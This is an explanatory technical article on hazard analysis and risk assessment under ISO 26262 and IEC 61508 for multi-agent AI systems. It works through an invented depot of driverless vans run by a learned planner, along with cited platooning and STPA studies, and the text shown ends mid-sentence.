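# Hazard analysis and risk assessment for multi-agent AI systems with ISO 26262 and IEC 61508

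## What the two standards require and what they assume

Hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) is the step in safety engineering where a team works out how a machine could hurt someone, rates each possibility, and sets the top-level requirements the design must meet. Two international standards define this step and the work that follows. IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers electrical, electronic and programmable electronic safety systems across industries. ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization, covers road vehicles.

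An agent is a vehicle, robot or program that chooses its own actions from what it observes. A multi-agent system is several agents whose actions affect one another, with or without a central planner. Examples include drone swarms, groups of cooperating software agents, and a depot where a learned central planner (a program trained on data instead of written rule by rule) directs 40 driverless vans. Much of the method carries over to such a depot. The difficulties come from a few assumptions both standards make about who designs a machine, where the machine ends and, for cars, who is driving.

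### Harm, hazard, risk and failure

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Physical injury or damage to people's health; IEC 61508 also counts damage to property or the environment | A loader's broken leg |
| Hazard | A potential source of harm | A van that does not brake on command |
| Risk | The probability of harm combined with its severity | The same brake fault carries more risk at a busy loading bay than in an empty lane |
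| Functional safety | The part of overall safety that depends on a safety-related system working correctly | A scanner that stops the van when somebody steps in front of it |
| Random failure | Hardware wearing out or breaking at an unpredictable moment | A brake valve that sticks after years of use |
| Systematic failure | A failure built in by specification, design or training, which returns whenever the same conditions return | Software that assumes a dry floor when it calculates stopping distance |

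Functional safety is narrower than safety. The 61508 Association's *What is IEC 61508?* limits the term to "active systems", so a fence around the loading bay lowers the risk but does not contribute to functional safety. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) also excludes fire, smoke, electric shock and similar hazards unless malfunctioning electronics directly cause them. ISO 26262 therefore covers a van battery fire caused by the charging controller overcharging the battery, but not one caused by a bad cell.

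The difference between random and systematic failure matters more for a fleet than for a single machine. A manufacturer can count random failures, such as valves sticking, per million hours, and a second valve helps because two valves seldom stick at the same moment. A wrong stopping distance in software is a systematic error. If 40 vans run that software, they may all misjudge their braking on the first wet morning, and a backup computer with the same code gives no protection. Errors that a neural network acquires in training are also systematic, and engineers have no failure rates for systematic errors. The 2025 voting draft of the third edition of IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, states that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified".

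### From hazard analysis to proof

IEC 61508 is the parent standard from which committees derive standards for particular sectors. Engineers can apply it directly where no sector standard exists. ISO 26262 adapts it for road vehicles. The corresponding standard for machinery, which includes warehouse robots, is IEC 62061. IEC 62061 covers groups of machines working together, and IEC (2021) extended it to non-electrical technologies.

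IEC 61508 sets out a safety lifecycle. The team defines the concept and scope, analyses hazards and risks, and writes overall safety requirements. It then allocates those requirements to electronic safety systems and to other measures, such as barriers or operating procedures. Design, installation and validation come next, and the lifecycle continues through operation, repair and modification until decommissioning. ISO 26262 keeps this order but uses different names for several steps.

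Under ISO 26262, a team analysing one van's brakes begins by defining the item, which is the system or systems whose function at vehicle level it will analyse. Here the function is braking on command. Loss of braking is a hazard. It becomes a hazardous event when combined with an operating situation in which it can cause harm, such as loaders crossing in front of the bay. The team rates that event for severity (how bad the harm would be), exposure (how common the situation is) and controllability (how well people can avoid the harm). The team also derives a safety goal from the event, which is a top-level requirement such as "the van shall not lose braking while moving". The three ratings determine how strict that goal is.

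A functional safety concept then states how the van will meet the goal, perhaps by detecting the loss of pressure and engaging a second brake circuit. Engineers break the concept down into hardware and software requirements, which normally inherit the goal's strictness, and build the van to meet them. Tests, analyses and reviews provide proof that the van meets each requirement. IEC suggests gathering the evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that the system meets every relevant requirement in its intended operating environment.

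Every later step in the chain refers back to the list of hazardous events, so a hazard that the team missed gets no safety goal, no design measure and quite possibly no test. The van can then pass validation with the hazard still in it. Decades of experience with brakes and steering help a team identify the hazards of one van, but there is much less experience with 40 vans under a learned planner, and some of the hazards arise only from interactions between vehicles.

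### What an integrity level is

A safety function, such as the scanner stop in the table above, brings the equipment to a safe state or keeps it there. IEC 61508 assigns each safety function a Safety Integrity Level (SIL), from 1 (lowest) to 4 (highest). ISO 26262 assigns each safety goal an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A (lowest) to D (highest). Where ordinary quality processes suffice, the team assigns a rating of QM (quality management) instead of an ASIL.

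An integrity level limits how often the developer's hardware may fail dangerously. IEC 61508 expresses this limit as an average probability of dangerous failure on demand (PFD) for functions that rarely have to act, and as an average frequency of dangerous failure per hour (PFH) for functions that act often or continuously. The level also determines which design and test techniques the team must use and how independent the people who check the work must be. The standards use these requirements for rigour to address systematic failure because nobody can calculate a rate for it.

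A SIL sets a numerical target for the whole safety function, but only the contribution from random failures can be calculated. By convention, IEC 61508 lets a developer treat the target as achieved once they have met all the standard's requirements, and it bases its requirements for systematic faults on "experience and judgement" from industrial practice. This seems reasonable for conventional control software, which has a long record of such practice, but the convention is less well supported for learned components because their record is much shorter.

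No one could simply measure whether a system meets the strictest targets. The most demanding target that IEC 61508 permits for a single system in continuous use is 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, or one in a billion hours. A thousand machines running day and night would need about 114 years to accumulate a billion hours, and the one failure expected in that time would be weak evidence of the actual rate.

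An integrity level is set as a requirement rather than measured on a finished system. An ASIL D braking goal means that losing the brakes would be very dangerous, however good the brakes are. The label "SIL 3 sensor" is shorthand, because IEC 61508 lets suppliers apply the standard to part of a safety function but gives no final SIL for that part alone. The third edition also distinguishes more clearly between the SIL that a function requires and the systematic capability that a component has achieved, which is the level up to which its development gives enough protection against built-in faults. An analyst who concludes that 40 "SIL 3 vans" make a SIL 3 fleet confuses required levels with achieved capability, and parts with complete safety functions.

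### Harm from a system that works as designed

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions. It expressly excludes "nominal performance", which is how well a system does its job when nothing has broken. For example, a van may fail to recognise a person crouching behind a pallet even though its camera works perfectly and its software runs exactly as written. The person is in danger, but the standard does not cover this failure because nothing has malfunctioned.

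A companion standard, ISO 21448 (2022), addresses this case for road vehicles as "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). It covers harm from functions that work as designed but are inadequate, and harm from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Engineers classify scenarios as hazardous or not and as known or unknown. They then try to reduce the number of known hazardous scenarios and, through testing and exploration, the number of unknown ones. ISO 21448 assigns no integrity levels of its own.

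This category is fairly limited in a conventional design, because engineers write down what the brake controller should do and most dangerous behaviour departs from what they wrote. A learned function has no complete written description of that kind. Developers supply training examples and an objective, and the resulting behaviour can be wrong in situations where no document stated what was right. Most of what people fear from AI in a vehicle therefore falls within the scope of ISO 21448, or at least on its border with ISO 26262. A planner adds more hazards of this kind. For example, it may learn to save time by sending vans through a narrow lane in quick succession, which leaves the loaders in the lane with nowhere to stand even though every van brakes correctly.

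IEC 61508 classifies the causes of hazards differently, which can confuse teams that work with both families of standards. It has no general counterpart to ISO 21448, and it counts mistakes in the safety requirements among the causes of systematic failure. An engineer from the process industry may therefore classify the failure to detect a person as systematic, while a colleague from the car industry calls it a performance limitation and sends it to another department. For a multi-agent system, it is safer to list all hazardous events together, whatever their cause, and record which standard will be applied to each. Otherwise, events that are hard to classify tend to have no one responsible for them.

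### The inherited assumptions

The assumptions that trouble a multi-agent analysis have to be inferred from the lifecycle, and there are four of them.

The lifecycle depends on a fixed specification. Requirements come before design, validation compares the product with the requirements, and ISO 26262 defines malfunctioning behaviour relative to design intent. IEC 61508 has a separate phase for modification and retrofit, but it assumes that someone plans and approves each change. A planner that retrains every week on the depot's traffic is always being modified. If it also learns during operation, it may no longer match the validated system after a few hours.

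Both standards also assume a responsible designer, a person or company that can set requirements for the whole system and make suppliers follow them. ISO 26262's rules for development shared among companies work through agreements between customer and supplier. If the depot operator instead bought the vans off the shelf from two manufacturers and the planner off the shelf from a software firm, each manufacturer could have a sound safety case for its own product, but nobody would have analysed the traffic.

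Third, both standards assume that the system has a boundary. IEC 61508 does call for a safety strategy that considers all the safety-related systems in combination, and ISO 26262 includes hazards from the interaction of electronic systems. But the scope of ISO 26262 is systems installed in series-production road vehicles, and the depot's planner runs on a server. A team that applied only ISO 26262 and read its scope literally would analyse the vans and leave out the planner, which decides where all of them go.

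ISO 26262 also assumes that a car has a driver. Its controllability rating considers whether people can react in time to avoid harm. These people can include bystanders, but it is normally the driver who reacts. IEC 61508 does not assume that equipment has someone in this role. It allows a person to be part of a safety-related system but does not cover human factors in design in detail.

A team can make some of these assumptions true by decision, but not the assumption that a driver is present, because the vans run without one. The team can freeze the planner's trained parameters and handle each retraining as a formal modification. The depot operator can accept responsibility for the whole site and refuse entry to any vehicle that the analysis did not cover. These decisions reduce the flexibility that may have been the reason for buying a learned planner, and the team should write them down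 as conditions on which the analysis depends.

### Where the revisions stand

IEC 61508 is in its second edition, the general part of which was published on 30 April 2010 (IEC, 2010). The consultancy Gofore (2025) attributes the third edition to technological change since then, much of which the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 already reflects. Voting on the third edition's general part, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (IEC, 2026), and on its software part closed on 13 November 2026. Afterwards, the catalogue entries for both parts still listed them as "in development", and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date. Until publication, a project that has to claim conformity should claim it to the 2010 edition.

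Several of the changes affect multi-agent work. The third edition clarifies how far the standard applies to AI. IEC requires the hazard analysis to consider malevolent and unauthorised actions, which at the depot would include someone sending false instructions to the vans. IEC also lists more detailed requirements on people's competence and the independence of those who check the work. The software part adds requirements on regression testing (repeating earlier tests after a change), which matters to anyone who retrains a planner.

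ISO 26262 is further from a new edition than IEC 61508. Comments on the working draft of the vocabulary part of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* closed on 3 March 2026, and ISO also lists the part on production and operation as a working draft. DIN, the German standards body, gives the part that contains HARA, now called "Concept phase", the new title "Product development at the item level" in its project entry *Road vehicles*. The scope statements in ISO's drafts still limit the standard to malfunctioning behaviour in series-production vehicles and exclude nominal performance. They suggest that the third edition will not change how ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 divide the subject, and the 2018 edition remains the one to use.

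Under the EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, if a manufacturer follows a harmonised standard, its product is presumed to meet the legal safety requirements that the standard covers. A harmonised standard is one whose reference the European Commission has published for this purpose. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, gives harmonised standards the same effect for high-risk AI systems.

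## Drawing the boundary around several agents

The item definition comes before HARA because a team can only list hazardous events for a system it has defined. The boundary is fairly easy to draw around the brakes of one van, but harder to draw around 40 vans and a planner, because no single vehicle provides the function people care about, which is moving goods through the depot without hitting anybody.

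### What the definition contains

*ISO 26262 Part 3.5* (2018), a practitioner's guide to this clause, lists what the boundary definition must include. The team names the elements of the item and its assumptions about how the item's behaviour affects the vehicle. It also records which functions this item and other items require from each other, and how functions are divided among the systems involved. The guide adds that a driver, mechanical parts and the environment may affect the item from outside. It doesn't list owners, presumably because a car normally has one manufacturer who answers for it. With several agents, the team should also record who owns each one.

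In this invented example, forty driverless vans carry goods between loading bays at a depot, at up to 25 km/h, 20 hours a day. A central planner sends each van a new path ten times a second. The planner was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts itself through trial and error to raise a numerical score. Each van has its own emergency braking. Workers cross the lanes on foot, and one remote supervisor can stop the whole fleet. A single company, the depot operator, owns the whole system.

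| Part of the definition | Entry for the depot |
|---|---|
| Function | Move goods between bays without injuring anyone |
| Elements | 40 vans, the planner and its server, the radio link, the supervisor's stop control |
| Needed from outside | Electric power and a correct map of the lanes |
| Operating conditions | Up to 25 km/h, 20 hours a day, people on foot in the lanes |
| Owner | The depot operator |

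The operating conditions need the most care, because a convenient condition can leave a real hazard out of the analysis. Workers take short cuts, but if the team writes that they cross only at marked points, it will not analyse a worker who cuts between two parked vans.

The definition should also describe the interface between the planner and the vans in more detail than a single table entry allows. At full speed, a van travels about 0.7 metres between one path and the next. The fleet receives 28.8 million paths in a working day, so a planner that got one path in a million wrong would still send about 29 bad paths a day. The definition should therefore state what a van does when a path is late, missing or physically impossible.

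### One item per agent

The most familiar choice is to treat each van as an item. The manufacturer knows the van and has probably analysed its brakes already. One analysis covers all 40 vans if they are identical.

Drawing the boundary around each van separately misses any hazard that takes two or more vans to produce. If every van stops where it is when it loses its radio signal, each has reached a safe state according to its own analysis, but 40 stationary vans can block the way out of a burning building. The analysis also leaves out the planner, since it isn't part of any van.

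ISO 26262 widens this gap by defining a common cause failure as the failure of two or more elements "of an item" from a single cause. If each van is a separate item, a software error that makes the whole fleet misjudge a wet floor does not meet that definition, and nothing prompts a team that analyzes dependent failures one item at a time to look for it. The definition of a cascading failure does extend to other items, so the team should still catch a fault in one van that triggers a fault in another.

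### One item for the whole group

If the team treats the depot as one item, it can examine these hazards, including what happens when two vans reach a crossing together or when the planner sends half the fleet down one lane. The wider boundary can also raise the ratings, since one failure may now hurt more people. *Functional Safety for Cooperative Systems* (Nilsson, Bergenhem and colleagues, 2013) even proposed an "ASIL E" for cooperating vehicles.

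Drawing one boundary around the planner and the vans makes the analysis much larger, so a sticking brake valve on one van is easy to overlook. The team also has to reopen the analysis for any new van model. Messages between the planner and the vans become internal, so nobody has to write down what a van's designers may assume about them. Because the planner falls outside ISO 26262's scope, the team would have to analyse the group under IEC 61508, where the term for the thing under analysis is "equipment under control".

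### Separate items with agreed assumptions

The vans and the planner can also be separate items. The people who build each one analyse it, and both sides agree in writing what each may expect of the other. The car industry already works this way with the "safety element out of context", which the chip maker Microchip's glossary, *Abbreviations and Definitions*, defines as a safety-related element developed without a specific item in mind. The supplier states its assumptions of use, and all of them need verification.

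This arrangement suits how companies buy things, but each team may rely too much on the other's safeguards. The planner's developers could rate a bad path as a minor problem because the vans' emergency braking will prevent a collision. The vans' developers could treat emergency braking as a rarely used backup because the planner keeps vans away from people. Each assumption looks reasonable alone, but together they leave neither team with a strict requirement for handling a bad path.

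Something similar appears in two published analyses of truck platoons, lines of trucks that follow one another closely under partly automatic control. Pezzano, Dhurjati and colleagues (2022), in *Final version Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment and Functional Safety Concept*, analysed mixed-brand platoons for the European project ENSEMBLE. For the version with a driver in every truck, they took the platooning function as the item and assumed that every system outside it worked. They also assumed that each truck's automatic emergency braking would "always intervene to prevent collision" if the platooning function failed to brake. Of 43 combinations of malfunction and situation, two were rated above QM, and both involved unrequested braking.

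Polinori, Rice and Monfalcone (2021), in *Hazard Analysis of Concept Heavy-Truck Platooning Systems*, a study for the US road safety agency NHTSA, also kept a driver in every truck but included the collision mitigation system in the analysis. They judged its failure to keep a safe distance to be the most safety-critical matter in the design. The ENSEMBLE team, by contrast, assumed that a very similar system would work. The comparison is imperfect because the platoon designs differ and the ENSEMBLE team also assumed alert, trained test drivers, which lowered its ratings.

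ENSEMBLE's analysis of a later concept, with no driver in the following trucks, produced 16 safety goals, ten of them at ASIL D, from 208 combinations. Pezzano and colleagues assumed that each following truck is responsible for its own safety and that only one independent malfunction occurs at a time. Under these assumptions, a truck that loses the path data from the truck ahead can still detect the road and act safely. The analysis therefore excludes the case where the path data fail while the truck's own sensors are faulty. At the depot, the corresponding case is a bad path sent to a van with a dirty camera.

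When items exchange messages, the analysis needs an assumption about whether the contents are correct, as well as whether the messages arrive. *C-ITS Deployment in Europe* (Sjöberg, Andres et al., 2016) describes how European car makers planned to secure messages between vehicles. A digital signature shows that nobody has altered a message and that the sender is trusted, but not that the contents are correct. Both sender and receiver therefore need plausibility checks, and a manufacturer that uses received data to control its vehicle does so on its own responsibility. Similarly, a depot van could receive an authentic path that would make it hit a worker.

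An assumption is only useful if someone can find out that it is false. For example, the planner's developers can rely on the assumption that a fully loaded van on a wet floor stops within a stated distance without help from the planner, and the operator can test it, whereas "the van avoids collisions" is too vague to test.

### A platooning prototype analysed at two levels

A team can draw more than one boundary. In *A Functional Safety Assessment Method for Cooperative Automotive Architecture*, Kochanthara, Rood and colleagues (2021) defined one item for each type of vehicle and another for the group. They tried this on platooning software that i-CAVE, a Dutch research project, had installed on a Renault Twizy, a small electric car. In the platoon, a person drives the leading vehicle and the followers drive themselves.

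The paper first divides the description of platooning into nine vehicle functions and six group functions, such as merging with another platoon, and derives 57 hazards from them. Combining the hazards with modes and situations gives 340 hazardous events, 200 of them at group level. Merging similar goals leaves 25 safety goals, although the paper splits these between the two levels as 14 and 11 in one place and as 16 and 9 in another.

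Four system architects then drew an architecture for the platoon using only components that already existed in the individual vehicles. A platoon has no hardware of its own, so each group requirement has to be built into a particular part of a particular vehicle. For example, the goal that a follower should accelerate in accordance with the leader led to a requirement that the leader's acceleration sensing must not pass on wrong values when it fails. An engineer who analysed only the follower could not have assigned that requirement to the leader.

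Tracing each goal back to possible causes gave 31 functional safety requirements, 16 from the vehicle level and 15 from the group level, with no overlap. Kochanthara and colleagues then searched the prototype's code and models for 13 common safety techniques, such as heartbeat messages that reveal a failed radio link. The prototype met six of the 31 requirements, three at each level. One unmet requirement was protection against an actuator software failure that sends wrong signals to the hardware that moves the vehicle. The project's architects confirmed the findings.

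The low score is weak evidence about platooning in general, because the Twizy was a sparse prototype and parts of its software did not exist yet. The check also left out hardware and could not establish whether a technique was strong enough for the ASIL in question. The 15 group requirements are more interesting. Kochanthara and colleagues take them as evidence that ISO 26262 misses the cooperative view, which is probably right, but the number does not measure how much it misses. Their method separates vehicle functions from group functions before anyone looks for hazards, so the two sets of requirements are unlikely to overlap, and a careful vehicle analysis might have found some of the 15 anyway. The prototype also had no central coordinator. The method allows for one, but the case study did not test it, and most of the difficulty at the depot lies in the planner.

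### Who can define the group

Somebody needs the authority to define a group item and make the suppliers respect it. Whether anyone has that authority depends largely on whether the group is a system of systems, which has four characteristics. Operational independence means each part does something useful by itself. Managerial independence means the parts have separate managers who run them for their own purposes. Evolutionary development means the parts and purposes keep changing, so the design is never finished. Emergent behaviour means the group does things that no part does alone.

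*Systems of Systems (SoS)* in SEBoK, an online reference for systems engineers, adds geographical distribution as a fifth characteristic. It treats operational and managerial independence as decisive, so a group without them is an ordinary system, however complicated.

| Mark | Truck platoon of mixed brands | Depot with one owner | Software agents from different firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational independence | Yes, each truck can drive alone | Weak, a van without the planner has no path | Yes, each agent works for its own firm |
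| Managerial independence | Yes, several makers and owners | No | Yes |
| Evolutionary development | Yes, trucks join, leave and change | Yes, but the operator can control changes | Yes, a firm can change its agent unannounced |
| Emergent behaviour | Yes, fuel savings from close following | Yes, congestion for example | Yes, two agents can keep reacting to each other |

The platoon has all four marks. Axelsson, a researcher at the Swedish institute SICS, points out that nobody owns a platoon, so the possible participants have to agree on its safety requirements and then build them into their own trucks. In *Towards Safe and Secure Systems of Systems*, Kobetski and Axelsson (2017) analysed a two-truck platoon under a central route manager and found that responsibility can easily become unclear between owners. The manager could order the platoon to dissolve, but the design did not specify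 whether the driver had to approve the order or the truck's controller could accept it alone. They also considered a platoon crossing a border between two route managers. A delayed order to dissolve might arrive after the second manager had taken over, while the second manager believed that the first had already dealt with it.

The depot is not a system of systems, which helps the analysis because one operator can define the whole site as an item, refuse an update and insist on a test. However, the vans can still produce congestion and near misses that nobody designed, and a retrained planner can produce new ones.

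Software agents from different firms are the hardest of the three cases. Suppose one firm's purchasing agent arranges deliveries with another firm's transport agent. If both firms have joined a scheme with agreed purposes, and its members can refuse service to anyone who breaks the rules, SEBoK would class the arrangement as collaborative. The members could then write a group definition together. If the arrangement has neither a central authority nor an agreed purpose, SEBoK would class it as "virtual", and nobody can write a group definition. Each firm can then only analyse its own agent, and would be unwise to assume much about the messages that agent receives.

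### The item in a centralised vehicle

The boundary is becoming harder to draw even inside a single car. Ward (2024), head of functional safety at the engineering firm HORIBA MIRA, notes in the presentation *Developments in ISO 26262* that the standard was developed around separate systems such as braking and steering. Newer designs move many functions onto central computers, and he asks, "So what is the 'item' now?" If braking shares a computer with steering and a dozen other functions, an item defined around braking either leaves out things that can interfere with it or includes much of the car. The depot has the same problem on a larger scale, since one planner directs the movement of 40 vehicles.

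The new "item level" title that DIN lists for Part 3 suggests that the third edition will keep the item as its unit of work, but the title alone is not enough to answer Ward's question.

Two levels of analysis make sense for the depot. The operator defines the whole site as one item and analyses it under IEC 61508. The van is a second item, analysed under ISO 26262. The operator also collects and tests the assumptions that the planner's developers and the van's developers make about each other's systems. The team should plan to revise both definitions, because Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade magazine, expects the hazard analysis to expose many considerations that the first item definition missed.

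## Finding the hazards, including those no single agent causes

Once the team has defined the depot and the van as items, it can list what could go wrong. Guide words prompt people to imagine each function malfunctioning. With System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the team looks for commands that are dangerous in a particular context, including commands from equipment that works properly. STPA takes longer, but most of the hazards that arise between vans are hard to find without it.

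### Guide words for each function

A guide word is a short prompt such as "more", "less" or "reverse". *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) describes guide words as a way to explore deviations from what a design is meant to do. For each function, the team works out what each word would mean. With five guide words and three functions, the depot team has 15 combinations to consider.

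| Guide word | The planner sends paths | A van brakes in an emergency | The supervisor stops the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of function | A van gets no path and halts where it is | The van hits a worker | Vans keep driving past an injured worker |
| Too much | The path has a sharper turn than a loaded van can make | Hard braking throws the load off | All 40 vans stop because of a fault in one |
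| Too little | The path ends in the middle of a crossing | The van slows but still reaches the worker | Some vans stop while others drive among them |
| Intermittent | The van stops and starts, and workers cannot predict it | The brakes grip and release | A van stops, then moves off again |
| Wrong time | The path suits the traffic of two seconds ago | Braking starts too late | The vans stop across an ambulance's route |

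The functions a team chooses matter as much as the words. A team that lists only the individual van's functions will fill in the middle column and miss the other two, where most of the problems involving several vans appear.

Even the full table can miss hazards that no single agent causes. Suppose two vans reach a crossing together, and each stops because it detects the other. The crossing stays blocked, although neither van's braking is lost, excessive, weak, intermittent or late.

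In *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety*, Odinokov and Yavorskiy (2026) use the term emergent harm for harm that comes from interactions in a system where every robot may be working as designed. One of their examples is a group of warehouse robots that deadlock. Deterministic harm, by contrast, has a traceable chain of cause and effect, as when an overheated brake fails to stop a robot in time, and engineers can usually reproduce it in tests.

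The two categories overlap in practice. A late position report is a traceable fault, but it may hurt someone only because the planner has sent a second van to the same place. The distinction still helps in checking a finished list. If all the entries are deterministic, the team has probably analysed the vans one at a time.

### STPA, step by step

Nancy Leveson of MIT developed STPA from the idea that accidents result from inadequate control, whether or not a part breaks. The Mars Polar Lander was lost without a broken part. As its legs unfolded during descent, they vibrated within their design limits, and sensors registered the vibration as a touchdown. The software then shut down the engines about 40 metres above the ground, because its specification required a shutdown after landing.

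Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, used STPA alongside older techniques to look for hazards from non-obvious interactions, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020). *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) notes that researchers have also begun to apply STPA to frontier AI systems.

**Losses and hazards.** The team first agrees on the losses it wants to prevent. At the depot these are injury to a person, damage to vans or goods, and a halt in deliveries. It then names the hazards, which in STPA are states of the whole system that will lead to a loss in worst-case conditions. Three cover most of the depot:

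- A van comes too close to a person or another vehicle.
- Vans occupy a route that people need in an emergency.
- People on foot have nowhere to walk or stand clear of moving vans.

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) advises keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards and leaving out individual components. "Brake failure" is a cause, and a team that lists it as a hazard tends to overlook other ways a van can get too close to somebody. Reversing each hazard gives a constraint, such as "vans must keep emergency routes clear".

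**Control structure.** Next the team draws what controls what. The supervisor and the planner sit above the vans, and each van's onboard controller sits above its brakes, steering and motor. Downward arrows represent commands and upward arrows represent feedback, such as position reports. The drawing alone can expose flaws. At the depot, it shows that the supervisor and the planner can both command the same van, and that the planner receives no message about an approaching ambulance.

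Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that a control structure does not usually show physical proximity. That is a serious omission for 40 vans in narrow lanes, so the team should keep a site map next to the diagram and go through both.

**Unsafe control actions.** A command can be unsafe in four ways, and the team checks each command against all four.

| How the command is unsafe | A path from the planner | A fleet stop from the supervisor |
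|---|---|---|
| Not given | A van standing across the fire exit gets no path | Vans keep moving while a worker lies in a lane |
| Given | The path leads into a stretch of lane that another van occupies | The vans stop in the lane that an ambulance needs |
| Too early, too late or out of order | A new path arrives just after a fleet stop | The stop reaches a van after it has hit someone |
| Ends too soon or lasts too long | A van keeps following its last path after losing the radio link | The stop ends while workers are standing among the vans |

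Whether a command is dangerous depends on context. A fleet stop protects a worker who has fallen in a lane, but it may also delay the ambulance coming for him. Because STPA is a worst-case method, the team records an unsafe command even when a safeguard exists. For example, a path that runs through a worker stays on the list even though the van has emergency braking. The ENSEMBLE platooning team instead assumed that emergency braking would always work.

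**Loss scenarios.** Finally the team works out why each unsafe command might occur, and how a safe command might still end badly. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, sorts the possibilities into four classes. Take the path that leads into an occupied stretch of lane:

1. The planner has the correct positions and sends the path anyway.
2. The planner has a wrong or old position. At 25 km/h, a van travels almost 14 metres in two seconds.
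3. The planner sends a safe path, but the van receives a different one, perhaps an earlier message that the radio link delayed.
4. The van receives a safe path and enters the occupied stretch regardless, for example by sliding on a wet floor.

For each class, the team looks for causes that involve a failure and causes that do not. Causes in the first class are hard to find when the planner is learned, because nobody wrote the rule that produced the path. For this reason, *RL-STPA* (2026) reinterprets the steps of STPA for controllers trained by reinforcement learning. The depot team can at least record the situations in which the planner sends such paths during simulation.

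### Why listing every combination fails

Forty vans make 780 pairs (40 × 39 ÷ 2). If the team checked each pair in ten situations against the four kinds of unsafe command, it would have 31,200 entries, which would take 2,600 hours at five minutes each. The entries would still leave out any event that requires three or more vans, such as a queue, and there are 9,880 groups of three.

Most of this work would be repetition. If the vans are identical, one pair meeting at a crossing can stand for all 780. The team can therefore sort interactions by type and analyse one example of each type in each kind of place where it could happen. Five types cover the depot:

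- **Space:** vans need the same stretch of lane.
- **Information:** an agent acts on a report that is missing, old or wrong.
- **Commands:** two sources direct the same van differently.
- **Joint action:** many vans do the same thing at once.
- **Effect on people:** traffic changes where people walk or what they expect.

Analysts have to split a group when its members are no longer interchangeable. Loaded and empty vans have different stopping distances, so a loaded van following an empty one should have its own entry.

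*Securing Safety in Collaborative Cyber-Physical Systems through Fault Criticality Analysis* (Hussain, Ali and Hong, 2023) instead groups interactions in vehicle platooning by four relationships. A fault in one vehicle can trigger a fault in another (influence), vehicles can share the same constraints (inheritance), their failures can have the same consequences (overlap), and a safeguard for one vehicle's fault can serve for an identical fault elsewhere (supplement). These categories are useful for tracing how a fault spreads, for example when a leader sends its followers a wrong acceleration command, but less useful for analysing a blocked crossing where nothing has failed.

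Kopeikin's 2024 MIT doctoral thesis, *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, extends STPA to unsafe combinations of commands from several controllers. He looks for gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in authority, using an algorithm that starts at an abstract level to keep the number of combinations manageable. At the depot, there is a gap if nobody is responsible for clearing stationary vans from an ambulance's path. Restarting the fleet is a transfer, because control passes from the supervisor back to the planner.

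### Ten hazardous events at the depot

Each event in the table needs a situation as well as a hazard, because vans blocking a lane are only a nuisance unless an injured person is waiting at the other end.

| No. | Hazardous event | Arises between | Type of interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A worker steps into a lane and the van does not brake | One van and a worker | None |
| 2 | A van brakes hard for no reason, and its load falls on a worker beside the lane | One van and a worker | None |
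| 3 | The planner has no report of a loader behind a parked van and sends another van through the space | Planner and van | Information |
| 4 | Two vans each yield to the other at a crossing, a worker walks between them, and both start | Two vans | Space |
| 5 | A van stops for a loader, but the planner has an old position for it and sends the next van into it | Planner and two vans | Information |
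| 6 | The supervisor stops the fleet for a fallen worker, and the planner's next path sets a van moving towards him | Supervisor, planner and van | Commands |
| 7 | All the vans stop at once and block an ambulance on its way to an injured worker | Whole fleet | Joint action |
| 8 | Vans queue across a walkway, and workers go round them into a traffic lane | Several vans | Effect on people |
| 9 | A loader lets one van pass in a narrow lane and steps out in front of the next | Two vans | Effect on people |
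| 10 | The fleet restarts after a stop while workers are standing among the vans | Whole fleet | Joint action |

Events 3 to 10 require more than one agent, and several of them can occur without a fault. Event 6 is easy to miss because both commands look reasonable. The planner sends a path every tenth of a second, so a van that follows the latest message would cancel the supervisor's stop almost immediately. The design has to give the stop priority until someone deliberately releases it.

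Leveson and Thomas describe an incident on Washington State car ferries that resembles Event 7. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. The ferries' motion triggered the devices, which were working as designed, and the disabled cars blocked the ferries until tow trucks arrived.

Some events have several possible causes. In event 1, the brakes may have failed or the van's software may have missed the worker, and both causes belong under the same event. A single cause can also affect the whole fleet, so some of these events are more likely than they would seem from counting individual faults.

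### Evidence from cooperative driving

*Applying Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis in the Context of Cooperative Driving* (Oscarsson, Stolz-Sundnes and colleagues, 2016) describes the use of STPA on a control module that the KTH Royal Institute of Technology was building for a competition. The vehicles had to exchange messages to merge two convoys and get through a junction. Working with the developers, the analysts identified seven hazards, nine control loops and 98 unsafe control actions.

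In one of the 98, the supervisory controller switches on cooperative cruise control without specifying which vehicle to follow. This can happen when every part is working, so an engineer using failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which starts with the ways each part can fail, might not find an obvious place to record it. The analysis also showed that the vehicle needed a way to detect loss of traction. The team changed the architecture several times after finding flaws while drawing the control structure.

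Oscarsson and colleagues argue that FMEA, fault trees and guide-word studies were not designed with several vehicles in mind. But they did not apply those methods to the same module, so their study cannot show how many of the 98 actions the older methods would have missed.

Leveson and Thomas make a stronger claim: in every comparison, STPA found all the causal scenarios that the older methods found and many more, often involving software or no failure at all. Leveson developed STPA and Thomas is one of its leading teachers, so independent comparisons would carry more weight. Kopeikin, whom Leveson supervised, found causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft had missed. That is encouraging, but a second analysis of any complicated system is likely to find something new. STPA probably finds more interaction hazards, because it makes people look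 for them, but these studies do not establish how many more.

### Fitting STPA into ISO 26262

STPA and HARA overlap without matching. Abdulkhaleq, Wagner and colleagues (2017), in *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture*, combined them on a fully automated car at the supplier Continental. They alternated between the two methods:

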